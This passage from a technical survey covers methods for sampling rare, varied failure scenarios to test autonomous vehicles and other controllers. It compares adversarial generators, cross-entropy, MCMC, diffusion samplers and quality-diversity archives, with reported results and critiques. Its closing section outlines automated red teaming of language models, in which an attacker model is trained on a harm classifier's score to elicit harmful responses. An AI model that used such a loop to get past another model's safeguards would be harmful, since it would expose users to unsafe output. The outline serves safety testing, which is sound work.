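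SaFeR beats ReGentS, SAFE-SIM and FREA on collisions, solvability and speed realism in both datasets. ADV-BMT causes more collisions than SaFeR but is less realistic. The comparison would be stronger if each rival were also tested at several settings, because a better setting might close part of the gap.

ADV-0's adversarial training seems to trade realism for more collisions rather than improve both, since collisions rose by 4.4 points while the trajectories became less likely. ScenePilot caused more collisions than ChatScene with fewer physically impossible moments. This may not be an improvement in both, because Ruan and colleagues judged impossibility by σ, a score that ScenePilot is trained to satisfy and ChatScene is not.

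The clearest improvement in realism at a nearly unchanged collision rate comes from a better traffic model, whereas adjusting a penalty weight trades danger for realism. When Li and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with the flow model and used no guidance, the collision rate with five controlled vehicles rose only from 48 to 49 percent. The share of off-road positions fell from 4.25 to 2.03 percent, and the average distance from the recorded end point fell from 7.14 to 5.28 metres. It is still unclear how many of those collisions are model errors.

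Any of these gains could also have come with a loss of diversity. A generator that repeated the van failure every time could still score well on collisions and realism. SaFeR and RiskFlow report no figure that would show this repetition. ADV-0 and ScenePilot report figures that come closer, but these compare each system only with simpler versions of itself, and neither paper's figures count different kinds of failure.

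## Can a generator sample every kind of failure in proportion?

Engineers can try to sample all failures in proportion to their likelihood, instead of searching for the worst or most likely one. The target is then the failure distribution p*(x), which combines fidelity and diversity. A generator departs from p*(x) if it misses a failure mode or produces an improbable collision too often. A generator that matched p*(x) would produce every mode at its realistic frequency, with no separate reward for variety or penalty for strange behaviour.

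The KL-penalised objective described earlier can have the same optimum, but training on rewards tends to drift away from it. Most of the methods below instead fit the generator to examples of failures. Because failures are rare, these methods often learn first from mildly dangerous scenarios and then from progressively worse ones.

### Fitting a simple distribution

The *cross-entropy method* restricts the generator to a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and looks for the member of that family closest to p*(x). Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, measure closeness by D(p*‖q), the divergence that penalises missed failures:

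D(p*‖q) = Σ p*(x) log p*(x) − Σ p*(x) log q(x)

The first sum does not depend on the generator, so the best generator is the one that gives true failures the highest average log-probability. The method finds it in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current generator, which at first is the nominal distribution p(x).
2. Rank them by how close they came to failure, and set a threshold that only the most dangerous 1 to 10 percent pass.
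3. Weight each of these by p(x)/q(x), to undo the generator's own preferences.
4. Fit a new generator to the weighted scenarios, and repeat until the threshold reaches actual failure.

Kroese and colleagues demonstrate this on a project of ten tasks with random durations averaging one unit each. They estimated the probability that the longest chain of dependent tasks would take at least 20 units. The threshold rose from 7.05 to 11.09, 14.69, 17.87 and 20. A million runs of the fitted generator then gave a probability of 1.72 in a million, with an estimated error of 2 percent. A million ordinary random runs gave 3 in a million, with an estimated error of 60 percent.

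The method samples failures poorly when the family is too simple to fit them. In the simplest test by Delecki and colleagues, a scenario consists of two numbers drawn from standard bell curves. It fails if the second number is above 3 and the first is either above 3 or below −3, so there are two separate failure regions. The single bell curve with the smallest D(p*‖q) is centered midway between them and is wide enough to reach both, so only about 31 percent of its samples fail. A mixture of two bell curves would do better, but in a real system nobody knows how many are needed.

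Importance weighting also breaks down when scenarios consist of many numbers, because the weight p(x)/q(x) is then a product of many factors. Suppose a scenario has 1,200 numbers and the fitted generator is off by a tenth of a standard deviation in each, in ways unrelated to failure. The weights then vary so much that a million scenarios carry about as much information as six drawn directly from p.

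Kroese and colleagues show the effect in a problem with 80 yes-or-no variables. The true probability was 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸, but a typical estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with an estimated standard error of 30 percent. That estimate was too low by more than five standard errors, so the method's own error estimate was not useful for detecting the problem.

### Moving from one failure to the next

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* needs no family of distributions. It starts from one failing scenario x and repeats three steps:

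1. Make a small random change to x, which gives a new scenario x′.
2. Simulate x′. If it does not fail, stay at x.
3. If it fails, move there with probability p(x′)/p(x), or with certainty if x′ is the more likely of the two.

The unknown failure probability μ cancels out of the ratio. If the chain can get from any failure to any other, it eventually visits failures in proportion to p*(x).

With many dimensions, the chain can take a very long time to sample failures in proportion. For a scenario made of 1,200 independent, normally distributed numbers, randomly changing each by half a standard deviation typically makes the scenario about 10⁶⁵ times less likely, so the chain almost never moves. Changes of a twentieth of a standard deviation are small enough for the chain to move, but it then needs at least 400 simulations to shift each number by one standard deviation.

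*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* takes longer steps by calculating which changes to a scenario would bring it closer to likely failures. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* applies it to a pendulum, a car at a crosswalk and a lunar lander. A hard boundary between safe and failing runs provides no gradient to follow, so the method replaces it with a smooth penalty on the distance to failure. In the pendulum test, 98 percent of its samples were failures, compared with 0.3 percent of ordinary random runs. In the crosswalk test, it found collisions involving unusual pedestrian movements, while the baselines found only collisions caused by sensor noise. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) also uses gradients, to estimate the probability of rare failures.

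Even with gradients, a chain seldom crosses between failure modes that are separated by harmless runs. A pendulum falling left and one falling right are separated in this way. The usual remedy is to run many chains from different starting points. For the lander, the researchers ran 30 chains and used an optimiser to find a starting point for each.

If every chain stays in its own mode, however, the share of samples in a mode depends on how many chains started there, not on how common the mode is. The pendulum results suggest that this happened, and that the chains found both modes but in the wrong proportions. Falls in one direction had an average log-likelihood of −28.1, and falls in the other −17.4. The average over all the Hamiltonian samples was −24.7, which implies that about two thirds of them were falls in the less likely direction. Failures from ordinary random simulation are true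 draws from p*(x), and their average was −18.4, which implies that only about one in ten were in that direction. This comparison rests on only about 30 random failures, but the gap is large.

The method also requires a simulator and a control program that are differentiable from end to end, so it cannot be used on a company's driving software tested as a black box.

### The weighted-likelihood flow model of 2020

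Neural networks can represent distributions far more complicated than a few bell curves. *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a *normalising flow*, a network that transforms a simple bell curve into a complicated distribution through reversible steps. Each scenario consisted of four numbers, which gave the starting position and velocity of a cyclist at an intersection.

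They trained the flow by *weighted likelihood*. A separate sampler π(x) collects scenarios, and the flow q(x) learns to make each one probable in proportion to a weight:

maximise Σ π(x) w(x) log q(x), where w(x) = r(x) + β p₀(x)

The risk r(x) rises towards 1 as the cyclist and the car get closer, and p₀(x) is a model of real cyclists learned from recorded traffic. The sampler moves towards scenarios where r(x) − γq(x) is high, which are dangerous scenarios that the flow does not yet produce often. So once the flow has learned one group of dangerous scenarios, the sampler moves on to others.

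The optimum is q(x) proportional to π(x)w(x), which is not the failure distribution p*(x). That distribution is proportional to a scenario's likelihood if the scenario is a failure, and is zero otherwise. The weight w(x) instead adds risk and likelihood, so a common but harmless cyclist can get a large weight, and so can a dangerous one who rides as no real cyclist would. The result also depends on which scenarios the sampler happened to draw.

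The experiments nevertheless showed early on that a flexible distribution does not prevent collapse. When Ding and colleagues gave a reinforcement-learning generator a mixture of several bell curves, one curve came to dominate, and 98 percent of the scenarios ended in a collision. When they replaced their sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, collisions reached 100 percent, but the samples stayed in one mode. Their own sampler also reached 100 percent, with 3,000 simulator queries instead of 1,000. They judged its coverage from plots rather than measuring it.

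### How diffusion-based failure sampling works

*Diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS), which Delecki and colleagues first posted in 2024, combines the stages of the cross-entropy method with a diffusion model. Its central idea is to give the model a *robustness* value as an extra input. Robustness is the margin by which a run avoided failure, such as the smallest distance between two cars. Training proceeds as follows:

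1. Draw 10,000 scenarios from p(x), simulate them and record the robustness of each.
2. Set a threshold at the robustness that the worst half of the runs fall below, and train the model to generate scenarios with a requested robustness.
3. Request 10,000 new scenarios, with target values spread evenly between the threshold and failure.
4. Simulate them and record the robustness they actually have, which may differ from what the model was asked for.
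5. Lower the threshold to the worst half of the new runs, add all of them to the data, and retrain on the runs that were below the previous threshold.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

For the F-16 autopilot, Delecki and colleagues kept the worst 30 percent instead of half. The robustness input lets the model learn from near misses how scenarios change as the margin shrinks, and extrapolate to failures it has hardly seen. In the two-number test, training took an average of 4 rounds with this input and 8 without it, and the share of samples that failed was slightly higher (0.90 compared with 0.83).

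Unlike the cross-entropy method, DiFS does not weight samples by p(x)/q(x). This avoids weights that vary wildly in high dimensions, but it also removes the correction for failures that the generator samples too often or too rarely. The nominal distribution enters only through the first batch. If the model starts to oversample one failure mode, it produces more training data for that mode, and no step in the algorithm restores the balance. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether the samples match p*(x).

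### Results on five test problems

To check the match, Delecki and colleagues needed true samples from p*(x), which they collected by ordinary random simulation. They converted the computing time to days on a single processor core:

| Problem | Numbers per scenario | Random runs | Failures per million runs | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | 2 | 10 million | 35 | negligible |
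| Pendulum | 100 | 20 million | 210 | 3.5 days |
| Intersection | 96 | 6 million | 200 | 4.2 days |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 2 billion | 0.56 | 520 days |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 1,200 | 10 million | 110 | 4.7 days |

The failure rate in the first row does not match the problem's definition, which implies about 3.6 failures per million. The other four problems have no simple answer to check against.

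DiFS, adaptive stress testing and a cross-entropy method with two bell curves then received the same number of simulations, which was 100,000 for the lander and the F-16. With so few random runs, the chance of seeing even one lander failure would be about 5 percent. The researchers drew 1,000 samples from each trained generator and compared them with 1,000 true failures. The *coverage score* is the share of true failures with a generated sample close by, and *density* measures how far the generated samples lie where true failures are common:

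| Test and method | Samples that fail | Density | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DiFS | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.876 |
| Lander, stress testing | 0.912 | 0.113 | 0.031 |
| Lander, cross-entropy | 0 | – | – |
| F-16, DiFS | 0.687 | 0.886 | 0.981 |
| F-16, cross-entropy | 0.424 | 0.742 | 0.341 |
| F-16, stress testing | 0.410 | 0.156 | 0.002 |

On the lander, stress testing had a higher failure rate than DiFS, but its samples came close to only 3 percent of the true failures. An engineer who compared only failure rates would have chosen stress testing, even though it had collapsed onto a few failures.

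These figures are averages over five training runs, and some varied widely between runs. On the F-16, the failure rate of stress testing averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.49, as we would expect if two runs had produced failures almost every time and three almost never. Coverage varied from run to run by 0.36 for the cross-entropy method and by 0.005 for DiFS.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a generator can approximate a whole failure distribution, although the tests included few failure modes. Delecki and colleagues looked for separate groups of disturbances in the four simulated systems and found them only in the pendulum and the lander, which had two each. The lander's two modes are drifts caused by a steady error in its readings. On the F-16, the high coverage means that DiFS reproduced the variation within what appears to be a single mode. None of the tests includes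 a mode that makes up only 1 percent of failures, and a generator with a coverage score of 0.876 could miss several such modes.

### Diffusion sampling at an intersection

DiFS starts every run from the same situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) adds the starting positions and speeds of two cars as inputs, so that one model can generate failures for many situations. The tested car enters a four-way intersection from the south, and a second car, the intruder, comes from one of the four roads. The generator controls the errors in the tested car's measurements of the intruder's position and velocity.

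They trained a separate model for each direction and compared it with the cross-entropy method. The true failures came from about 770 million random simulations, which occupied a computer cluster for three weeks:

| Intruder comes from | Failures per million random runs | Diffusion: samples that fail / coverage | Cross-entropy: samples that fail / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% / 0.80 | 0% / – |
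| West | 21.7 | 0.94% / 0.43 | 0.69% / 0.24 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.60% / 0.78 | 1.38% / 0.38 |
| North | 757 | 0.48% / 0.90 | 1.30% / 0.48 |

The diffusion model had better coverage in every direction, but its efficiency varied widely. It produced failures about 147,000 times as often as random simulation in the south scenario, but only 6 times as often in the north scenario, where more than 99 percent of its samples were harmless after 90 hours of training.

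Wang and colleagues describe an occasional trade-off between failure rate and coverage. In the north scenario, for example, the cross-entropy method made the car fail almost three times as often, with about half the coverage. The trade-off does not hold across scenarios, since the diffusion model had its highest failure rate in the south and good coverage there too.

Some of the true failures the model missed in the south came from cars steering abnormally after they had collided. This looks like a quirk of the simulator, and a model that matched p*(x) perfectly would reproduce it.

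A follow-up experiment shows the trade-off more clearly because it starts from the same models. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) wanted a car to sample its own possible failures while driving, but the original model needed 1,000 correction steps per sample. They trained a second network to imitate that model in one step, partly with the adversarial training used in GANs. This cut the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds.

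The failure rate rose and coverage fell in all four scenarios. In the north scenario, the fast model had largely collapsed, with coverage dropping from 0.90 to 0.20 while the failure rate rose from 0.48 to 2.32 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fast model has comparable quality, which reasonably describes the south scenario, where coverage fell only from 0.80 to 0.74, but not the north.

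### A commercial truck planner

All the systems above are simple control programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple academic driving rule crashed in 40 percent of random runs, while Torc's commercial planner crashed in none of 2,000.

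| Method | Runs that end in a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 0 of 2,000 | – |
| Stress testing | 94.6% of 300 | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 3.1% of 300 | −1,491 |

The noise in the DiFS collisions was far more probable, although part of the gap may come from differences in run length, since the sum stops at the collision. Stress testing again produced many implausible failures. Warner and colleagues report that it collapsed onto a similar pattern, even though they trained it with soft actor-critic, which rewards random actions.

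The researchers also write that DiFS found more diverse failures, but there is little evidence for this. Their detailed analysis of failure types covers only the stress-testing collisions, which it sorts into three groups. DiFS produced nine collisions in its test runs. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planner. Coverage can't be scored because random simulation found no true failures to compare with. Checking that a sampler covers a system's failures gets harder as the system gets safer, so this will be the normal situation for a system good enough to deploy.

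### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Generative flow networks* offer another way to avoid collapse. They build a scenario step by step, as a reinforcement-learning generator does, but learn to produce each finished scenario x with a probability proportional to its reward R(x). If testers set R(x) to p(x) for scenarios that end in failure and to zero for all others, the target distribution is p*(x).

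The name comes from a comparison with water in a network of pipes. A total flow Z enters at the starting situation and splits at every choice. At each junction, as much flows out as flows in, and the amount that reaches each finished scenario equals its reward. The generator picks each next step with probability proportional to the flow through that pipe.

To learn such a flow, the network can use a condition called *trajectory balance*, which must hold for every path to every scenario:

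Z · (probability of the path forwards) = R(x) · (probability of the path backwards)

The backward probabilities give the probability of retracing a finished scenario to the start along each path, so they add up to 1 over all the paths that lead to that scenario. Summing the equation over those paths gives Z · P(x) = R(x), so P(x) = R(x)/Z. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the original equation.

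A flow network avoids the preference for outcomes with many paths that an entropy bonus creates, because it divides each destination's reward among the paths that lead there. In the earlier example with 35 paths to one destination and 7 to the other, a perfectly trained flow network visits both equally often.

*Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (Serruya and Katz, 2026) applies the idea to stress scenarios for financial markets. Each scenario describes how six quantities, including interest rates, trading volumes and a volatility index, change over 12 months. A separate model predicts the return of the S&P 500 share index over the following year, and the reward is the size of the predicted loss. Limits taken from historical data prevent implausibly large monthly changes.

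They compared the flow network with two reinforcement-learning methods, REINFORCE and soft actor-critic, and with Markov chain sampling, on scenarios starting just before three crises. Diversity is the average distance between pairs of scenarios. Similarity is the average correlation of the 50 highest-risk scenarios with what really happened:

| Method | Diversity: 2002 / 2008 / 2021 | Similarity: 2002 / 2008 / 2021 |
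|---|---|---|
| Flow network | 109 / 550 / 399 | 0.27 / 0.28 / 0.43 |
| REINFORCE | 94 / 402 / 229 | 0.07 / −0.56 / 0.37 |
| Soft actor-critic | 260 / 136 / 264 | −0.25 / 0.38 / −0.14 |
| Markov chain | 182 / 186 / 165 | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.10 |

The flow network had the highest diversity in two of the three crises and the highest similarity in two. Its best result is that it was the only method with a clearly positive similarity in all three. In 2002, however, two other methods were considerably more diverse. Serruya and Katz attribute soft actor-critic's high score to a mixture of a few good scenarios and many poor ones. They may be right, but soft actor-critic also ranks first in 2002 on their adjusted score, which is meant to correct for this.

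The paper's figures for extreme losses are hard to use. It defines one measure as the loss at the 95th percentile and another as the average loss beyond that point. Under these definitions, the average must be at least as large as the 95th-percentile loss, but the reported average is smaller.

The study tests sampling in proportion to reward, but not sampling from p*(x), because the reward doesn't include a scenario's probability. The sampler should produce a predicted loss of 40 percent twice as often as one of 20 percent, although large losses are rarer in reality. The model that predicts the losses was also weak, and in two of the three crises it did worse than a constant forecast of the average return. Serruya and Katz argue that proportional sampling handles such errors well because it doesn't seek only the highest prediction, and the similarity scores give this some support.

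### What the samplers need in advance

The samplers need a nominal distribution p(x), which the researchers in these studies chose by hand. Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise "to ensure a reasonable failure rate". Taken literally, their setting has a standard deviation of about 65 lane widths. Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as an upper bound that any acceptable sensor must stay within, so they do not have to measure a real one. This can be a sensible basis for a safety requirement, but the resulting failures do not appear in the proportions a real truck would experience.

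Such noise models can also assume the wrong kind of error. The lander failures that DiFS found involved a steady offset in the readings. If the errors in 200 readings are independent, an average offset of 0.35 standard deviations arises by chance in only about 7 of 10 million runs, but a slightly miscalibrated sensor would produce the same offset on every flight. Even a sampler that matched p*(x) perfectly would therefore make the resulting failure look extremely rare.

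*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) starts from a learned model of scenarios instead of a hand-written one and multiplies each scenario's probability by exp(βS), where S is the scenario's danger score. It proves that this reweighting makes failures more common exactly when they score higher than other scenarios. But as with a KL penalty, the reweighted distribution keeps the learned model's errors.

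The samplers also need a way to find the first failures. Lowering a threshold in stages works if near misses resemble failures. At the street crossing, near misses with the van probably do, because the distance shrinks slightly if the girl steps out slightly later. Low-sun failures may have no similar near misses, if the camera either detects the pedestrian in time or loses her completely. These failures occur 3 times in a million passes, so a first batch of 10,000 random runs has a 3 percent chance of containing one. If it contains none, the later rounds train the model on near misses with the van, and the low-sun failures may never appear.

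Even a sampler with none of these problems can miss a rare mode, as at the street crossing. Wang and colleagues first tried to train one model for all four directions at the intersection. Failures with an intruder from the north soon dominated the training data, and the model missed the others. If intruders come from each direction equally often, the random simulations imply that 87 percent of all failures involve the north and only one in 600 the south. A perfect sampler would need to produce about 1,800 failures for a 95 percent chance of including one from the south. Training a separate model for each direction solved the problem, but only because the researchers could list the four directions in advance.

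## Do novelty rewards and archives produce more varied failures?

When testers can say in advance how failures should differ, as with the four directions at the intersection, they can make the search look for every kind on the list. *Quality-diversity search* does this by returning a collection of scenarios, each the best of its kind found so far. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which *DEI* (2026) describes in outline. For scenario testing it works as follows:

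1. Choose a score and a few *descriptors*, which are numbers that describe how a simulated run unfolded, such as the side on which the car was hit.
2. Divide the range of each descriptor into intervals. The resulting grid of cells is the *archive*.
3. Simulate some random scenarios and store each one in the cell that matches its descriptors.
4. Pick a stored scenario, change it slightly and simulate the result.
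5. Keep the new scenario if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the one already there.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the simulation budget runs out.

A scenario competes only with others in its own cell, so one very successful failure cannot crowd out the rest.

Random sampling rarely fills such a grid, as *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) points out. Suppose a descriptor is the average size of 100 steering changes, each drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum. More than 99.9 percent of random scenarios then have an average between 40 and 60 percent of the maximum, which covers only two of ten equal intervals. To reach the others, the search has to build on the unusual scenarios it has already found.

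### A grid of nine cells

At the street crossing, engineers might choose two descriptors: the part of the car's front that the pedestrian hits or comes closest to (left, middle or right), and the car's speed at that moment (low, medium or high). The score is 1 for a collision and e^(−d) for a miss by d metres. Seven simulations could go like this:

| New scenario | Cell | Score | Effect on the archive | Cells filled | Sum of scores |
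|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss by 0.7 m | Left, low | 0.50 | Fills an empty cell | 1 | 0.50 |
| Miss by 1.2 m | Right, medium | 0.30 | Fills an empty cell | 2 | 0.80 |
| Collision | Middle, high | 1.00 | Fills an empty cell | 3 | 1.80 |
| Collision | Middle, medium | 1.00 | Fills an empty cell | 4 | 2.80 |
| Collision | Left, low | 1.00 | Replaces the 0.7 m miss | 4 | 3.30 |
| Miss by 1.6 m | Middle, high | 0.20 | None, as the collision there scores higher | 4 | 3.30 |
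| Miss by 2.3 m | Left, medium | 0.10 | Fills an empty cell | 5 | 3.40 |

The search has filled five of nine cells, or 56 percent, a share that papers on these methods usually call *coverage*. The sum of the scores, 3.40 out of a possible 9, is the *quality-diversity score*, which rises when the search fills an empty cell or finds a higher-scoring scenario for a filled one. Coverage does not count failures, since only three of the five stored scenarios are collisions.

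### CaDRE

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *CaDRE*, applied this kind of search to recorded traffic. Their program takes a 15-second scene from the nuPlan dataset and works out the acceleration and steering of one vehicle near the tested car. It then changes both at every time step, within limits of 2 metres per second squared and 22.5 degrees, and calculates the vehicle's new path. The tested car follows its recorded route, but brakes hard and swerves when a vehicle comes within 5 metres in front of it.

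The score is the one in the example above, except that a scenario scores zero if the altered vehicle hits a third vehicle. The archive has three descriptors:

- the average size of the steering changes, in 10 intervals
- the time of impact, or of closest approach if there is none, in 20 intervals
- the direction from which the other vehicle reaches the tested car, in 20 intervals

This gives 4,000 cells. The program draws batches of changes from a bell curve instead of varying stored scenarios one at a time. After each batch, it moves and reshapes the curve towards the changes that filled new cells and, with lower priority, towards those that most improved a filled cell. If a batch does neither, the search restarts from a stored scenario, favouring those surrounded by empty cells.

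Huang and colleagues tested the program on a turn across traffic, a high-speed lane change and a U-turn, altering each of the five nearest vehicles in separate runs. They compared it with five other methods. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, here with 36 generators in parallel, and SVPG adds an entropy term and a force that pushes the generators apart. GOOSE uses reinforcement learning to bend a smooth path, and CMA-ES searches for a single best scenario. The table gives the share of cells filled and the quality-diversity score, which has a maximum of 4,000:

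| Method | Turn across traffic | Lane change | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDRE | 56.5% / 1,884 | 54.1% / 1,375 | 54.2% / 1,699 |
| SVPG | 21.9% / 553 | 26.5% / 437 | 29.0% / 665 |
| REINFORCE | 21.0% / 551 | 24.3% / 472 | 28.6% / 731 |
| GOOSE | 27.9% / 429 | 25.7% / 443 | 14.1% / 325 |
| CMA-ES | 18.2% / 489 | 16.3% / 347 | 22.8% / 502 |
| Random search | 14.0% / 285 | 16.2% / 209 | 18.8% / 320 |

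With the same number of simulations as its rivals, CaDRE filled about twice as many cells in each scene as the rival that filled the next most. The paper reports 158, 123 and 90 percent more coverage, but it compares CaDRE with the rival that had the highest quality-diversity score, not the one that filled the most cells. CaDRE's stored scenarios also had the highest average scores, at 0.83, 0.63 and 0.79.

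The comparison favours CaDRE because only CaDRE was searching for scenarios to fill this grid. It is good evidence that a search can produce variety along chosen axes, but it does not show that the other methods found fewer kinds of failure under another definition. Many of the filled cells contain near misses. Since a collision scores 1 and nothing scores below zero, an average of 0.63 means that at most 63 percent of the stored lane-change scenarios were collisions with the tested car.

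Most of the advantage comes from the existing quality-diversity algorithm. Huang and colleagues report that their new restart rule improved the quality-diversity score by up to 33 percent, but that figure is for one vehicle in the lane-change scene. Averaged over all five vehicles, the gain was 7 percent at one setting of the rule and zero at the other.

The limits on steering and acceleration also do little to ensure realism. At 72 km/h, a car with a 3-metre wheelbase and its wheels turned 22.5 degrees would need a sideways acceleration of about 55 metres per second squared to follow the calculated path, but ordinary tyres can provide only around 10. CaDRE allows the manoeuvre because its model of vehicle motion ignores skidding, and using the size of steering changes as a descriptor pushes the search towards extreme ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the program also ignores lanes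 and barriers.

### Archives compared with an entropy bonus

Comparing SVPG with REINFORCE gives a rough idea of what an entropy bonus achieves on the same task. SVPG filled only 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points more cells than REINFORCE, and its scenarios scored lower on average in all three scenes, for example 0.41 against 0.49 in the lane change. The table includes only one version of SVPG, so a different entropy weight might have done better.

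An entropy bonus spreads probability across whichever dimensions the generator varies, so it can reward many slightly different approaches to the same rear-end collision. An archive with a descriptor for the direction of impact would put them in one or two cells and keep only the best in each. To fill the remaining cells, the search would have to find impacts from other directions.

A failure stored in an archive also stays in its cell until a higher-scoring one replaces it, so the search can return to a rare failure that a trained generator might have stopped producing.

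An entropy bonus has the advantage that nobody has to choose descriptors. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) calls choosing the success condition, score and descriptors the main difficulty in designing one quality-diversity algorithm, and says this choice requires expert input.

### Novelty search at equal budgets

*Novelty search* replaces the grid with a growing list of scenarios and rewards a new one for its distance from those already there, much like the trajectory-dissimilarity reward of 2019. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls this an unstructured archive. It is useful where a grid works badly. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) lists such cases: descriptors with no upper limit, too many descriptors, and reachable combinations that form an irregular shape or have gaps.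 However, someone still has to choose how to measure the distance between scenarios.

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, added novelty to INDAGO, a tool for testing controllers trained by reinforcement learning. INDAGO uses a small neural network to predict which scenarios will fail, searches for those with the highest predicted probability, and simulates only the ones it selects. The new version, INDAGO-Nexus, also tries to maximise the distance from scenarios it has already selected. The team ran each version 50 times and grouped the failures by the path or motion of the controlled vehicle or robot:

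| Controller | Kinds of failure per run, INDAGO | Kinds of failure per run, INDAGO-Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 5 | 7 |
| Driving on a track | 3 | 5.5 |
| Humanoid robot | 1 | 1 |

These are medians. In parking, the extra variety came with fewer failures overall, a median of 10 instead of 14.5.

Novelty may not have caused the whole improvement, because INDAGO-Nexus also restarts when its search stalls, which could add variety by itself. At the end of each search, the program can select either the scenario with the best balance of novelty and predicted failure or the one most likely to fail. The balanced choice produced more kinds of failure in parking (7 versus 3 or 4) but slightly fewer in driving (5 or 5.5 versus 6).

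Both versions also begin with scenarios in which the controller failed during training. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a search started this way can return known failures, so they count only new ones. Some of the failures in the table may therefore be repeats.

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, set a harder test by including random search. They tested an industrial parking system with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle. Each scenario consisted of three numbers: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. To find out where the failures were, the team simulated 15,625 evenly spaced scenarios, of which 558 failed. They then gave each method 2,000 simulations and measured the average distance from these known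 failures to the nearest failure the method had found:

| Method | Failures found in one run | Average distance over ten runs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search (NSGA-II) | 429 | 0.231 |
| Genetic search with a novelty objective | 137 | 0.153 |
| Random search | 89 | 0.073 |

The novelty objective and a rule that replaced the weakest scenarios with random ones together spread the failures out. Random search still covered the failures best, although it found the fewest. Sorokin and colleagues explain that a search that optimizes two scores converges on the curve of best trade-offs between them, whereas the failures fill a region.

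Random search did well partly because failures were common, at 3.6 percent of scenarios. Under the team's strictest definition, only 0.4 percent of scenarios failed, and the difference between random search and novelty search was no longer statistically significant. At the street crossing, with 10 failures in a million passes, 2,000 random runs would have only a 2 percent chance of finding any failure. The study therefore supports including random search as a baseline, but not relying on it for a system that seldom fails. *Dynasto* (2026), which searches for dangerous starting conditions in driving tests, also found no significant difference between genetic and random search in the number of failure patterns.

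### When the descriptors miss the cause

An archive can be full even when all its failures have the same cause. In the example of the nine cells at the crossing, the car might always brake too late for anyone who emerges from behind the van. By changing when the girl steps out and how fast she runs, the search can make her hit the left, middle or right of the car at a low, medium or high speed. It then fills all nine cells with collisions and gets the maximum score of 9, but one repair to the software would prevent them all.

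The same archive can also lose a failure that the search has found. Suppose the search produces a low-sun failure in which the pedestrian hits the middle of the car at high speed. That cell already contains a van collision with a score of 1. The new collision also scores 1, which is not an improvement, so the program discards it. CaDRE uses the same rule and the same maximum score, so the first collision to reach a cell stays there.

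A descriptor for whether the camera detected the pedestrian would separate these two failures, but the engineers would need to see inside the car's software and already suspect the camera. They also can't add every descriptor they think of, because each new one with ten intervals makes the grid ten times as large. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that existing driving tests leave gaps because they treat variety in the scenarios, in the car's actions and in the rules it breaks separately.

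Empty cells are also hard to interpret, because the scenario may be impossible or the search may have failed to find it. CaDRE left more than 40 percent of its cells empty, and Huang and colleagues suspect that many of those combinations are impossible. In the turn across traffic, for example, no vehicle starts near the front of the tested car, so an early frontal impact is extremely difficult to produce.

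### Filled cells are not frequencies

An archive doesn't show how often its failures would happen. CaDRE's score does not include the nominal distribution p(x), so a swerve that no driver has ever made fills a cell just as well as an ordinary lane change made too late. The share of cells filled, 56.5 percent, is therefore not an estimate of the probability that the car will crash.

Engineers could make the archive more realistic by scoring each failure scenario by p(x). Each cell would then contain the most likely failure of its kind, and implausible scenarios would be easy to recognise by their low scores. But the scores would not add up to a failure rate. If 5,000 equally likely paths lead to one cell and 10 lead to another, the first kind of failure happens 500 times as often, but the archive contains one scenario of each, with the same score.

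## Does the trade-off also appear when language models are tested?

The trade-off does appear in tests of language models, where the scenario is a prompt. Developers look for unsafe behaviour by *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a model respond in ways it should not, for example with insults or help with a crime. In *automated red teaming*, a second language model writes the prompts. This *attacker* is the adversarial generator, and the *target* is the system under test. Training usually repeats four steps:

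1. The attacker writes a prompt.
2. The target responds.
3. A *classifier*, often a third language model, estimates the probability that the response is harmful.
4. The attacker receives this probability as its reward, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely.

Testers commonly count a probability above 0.5 as a failure. The usual objective is the KL-penalised one described earlier, with the harm score as R(x) and an ordinary pretrained language model as the reference. The penalty keeps the attacker writing natural language.

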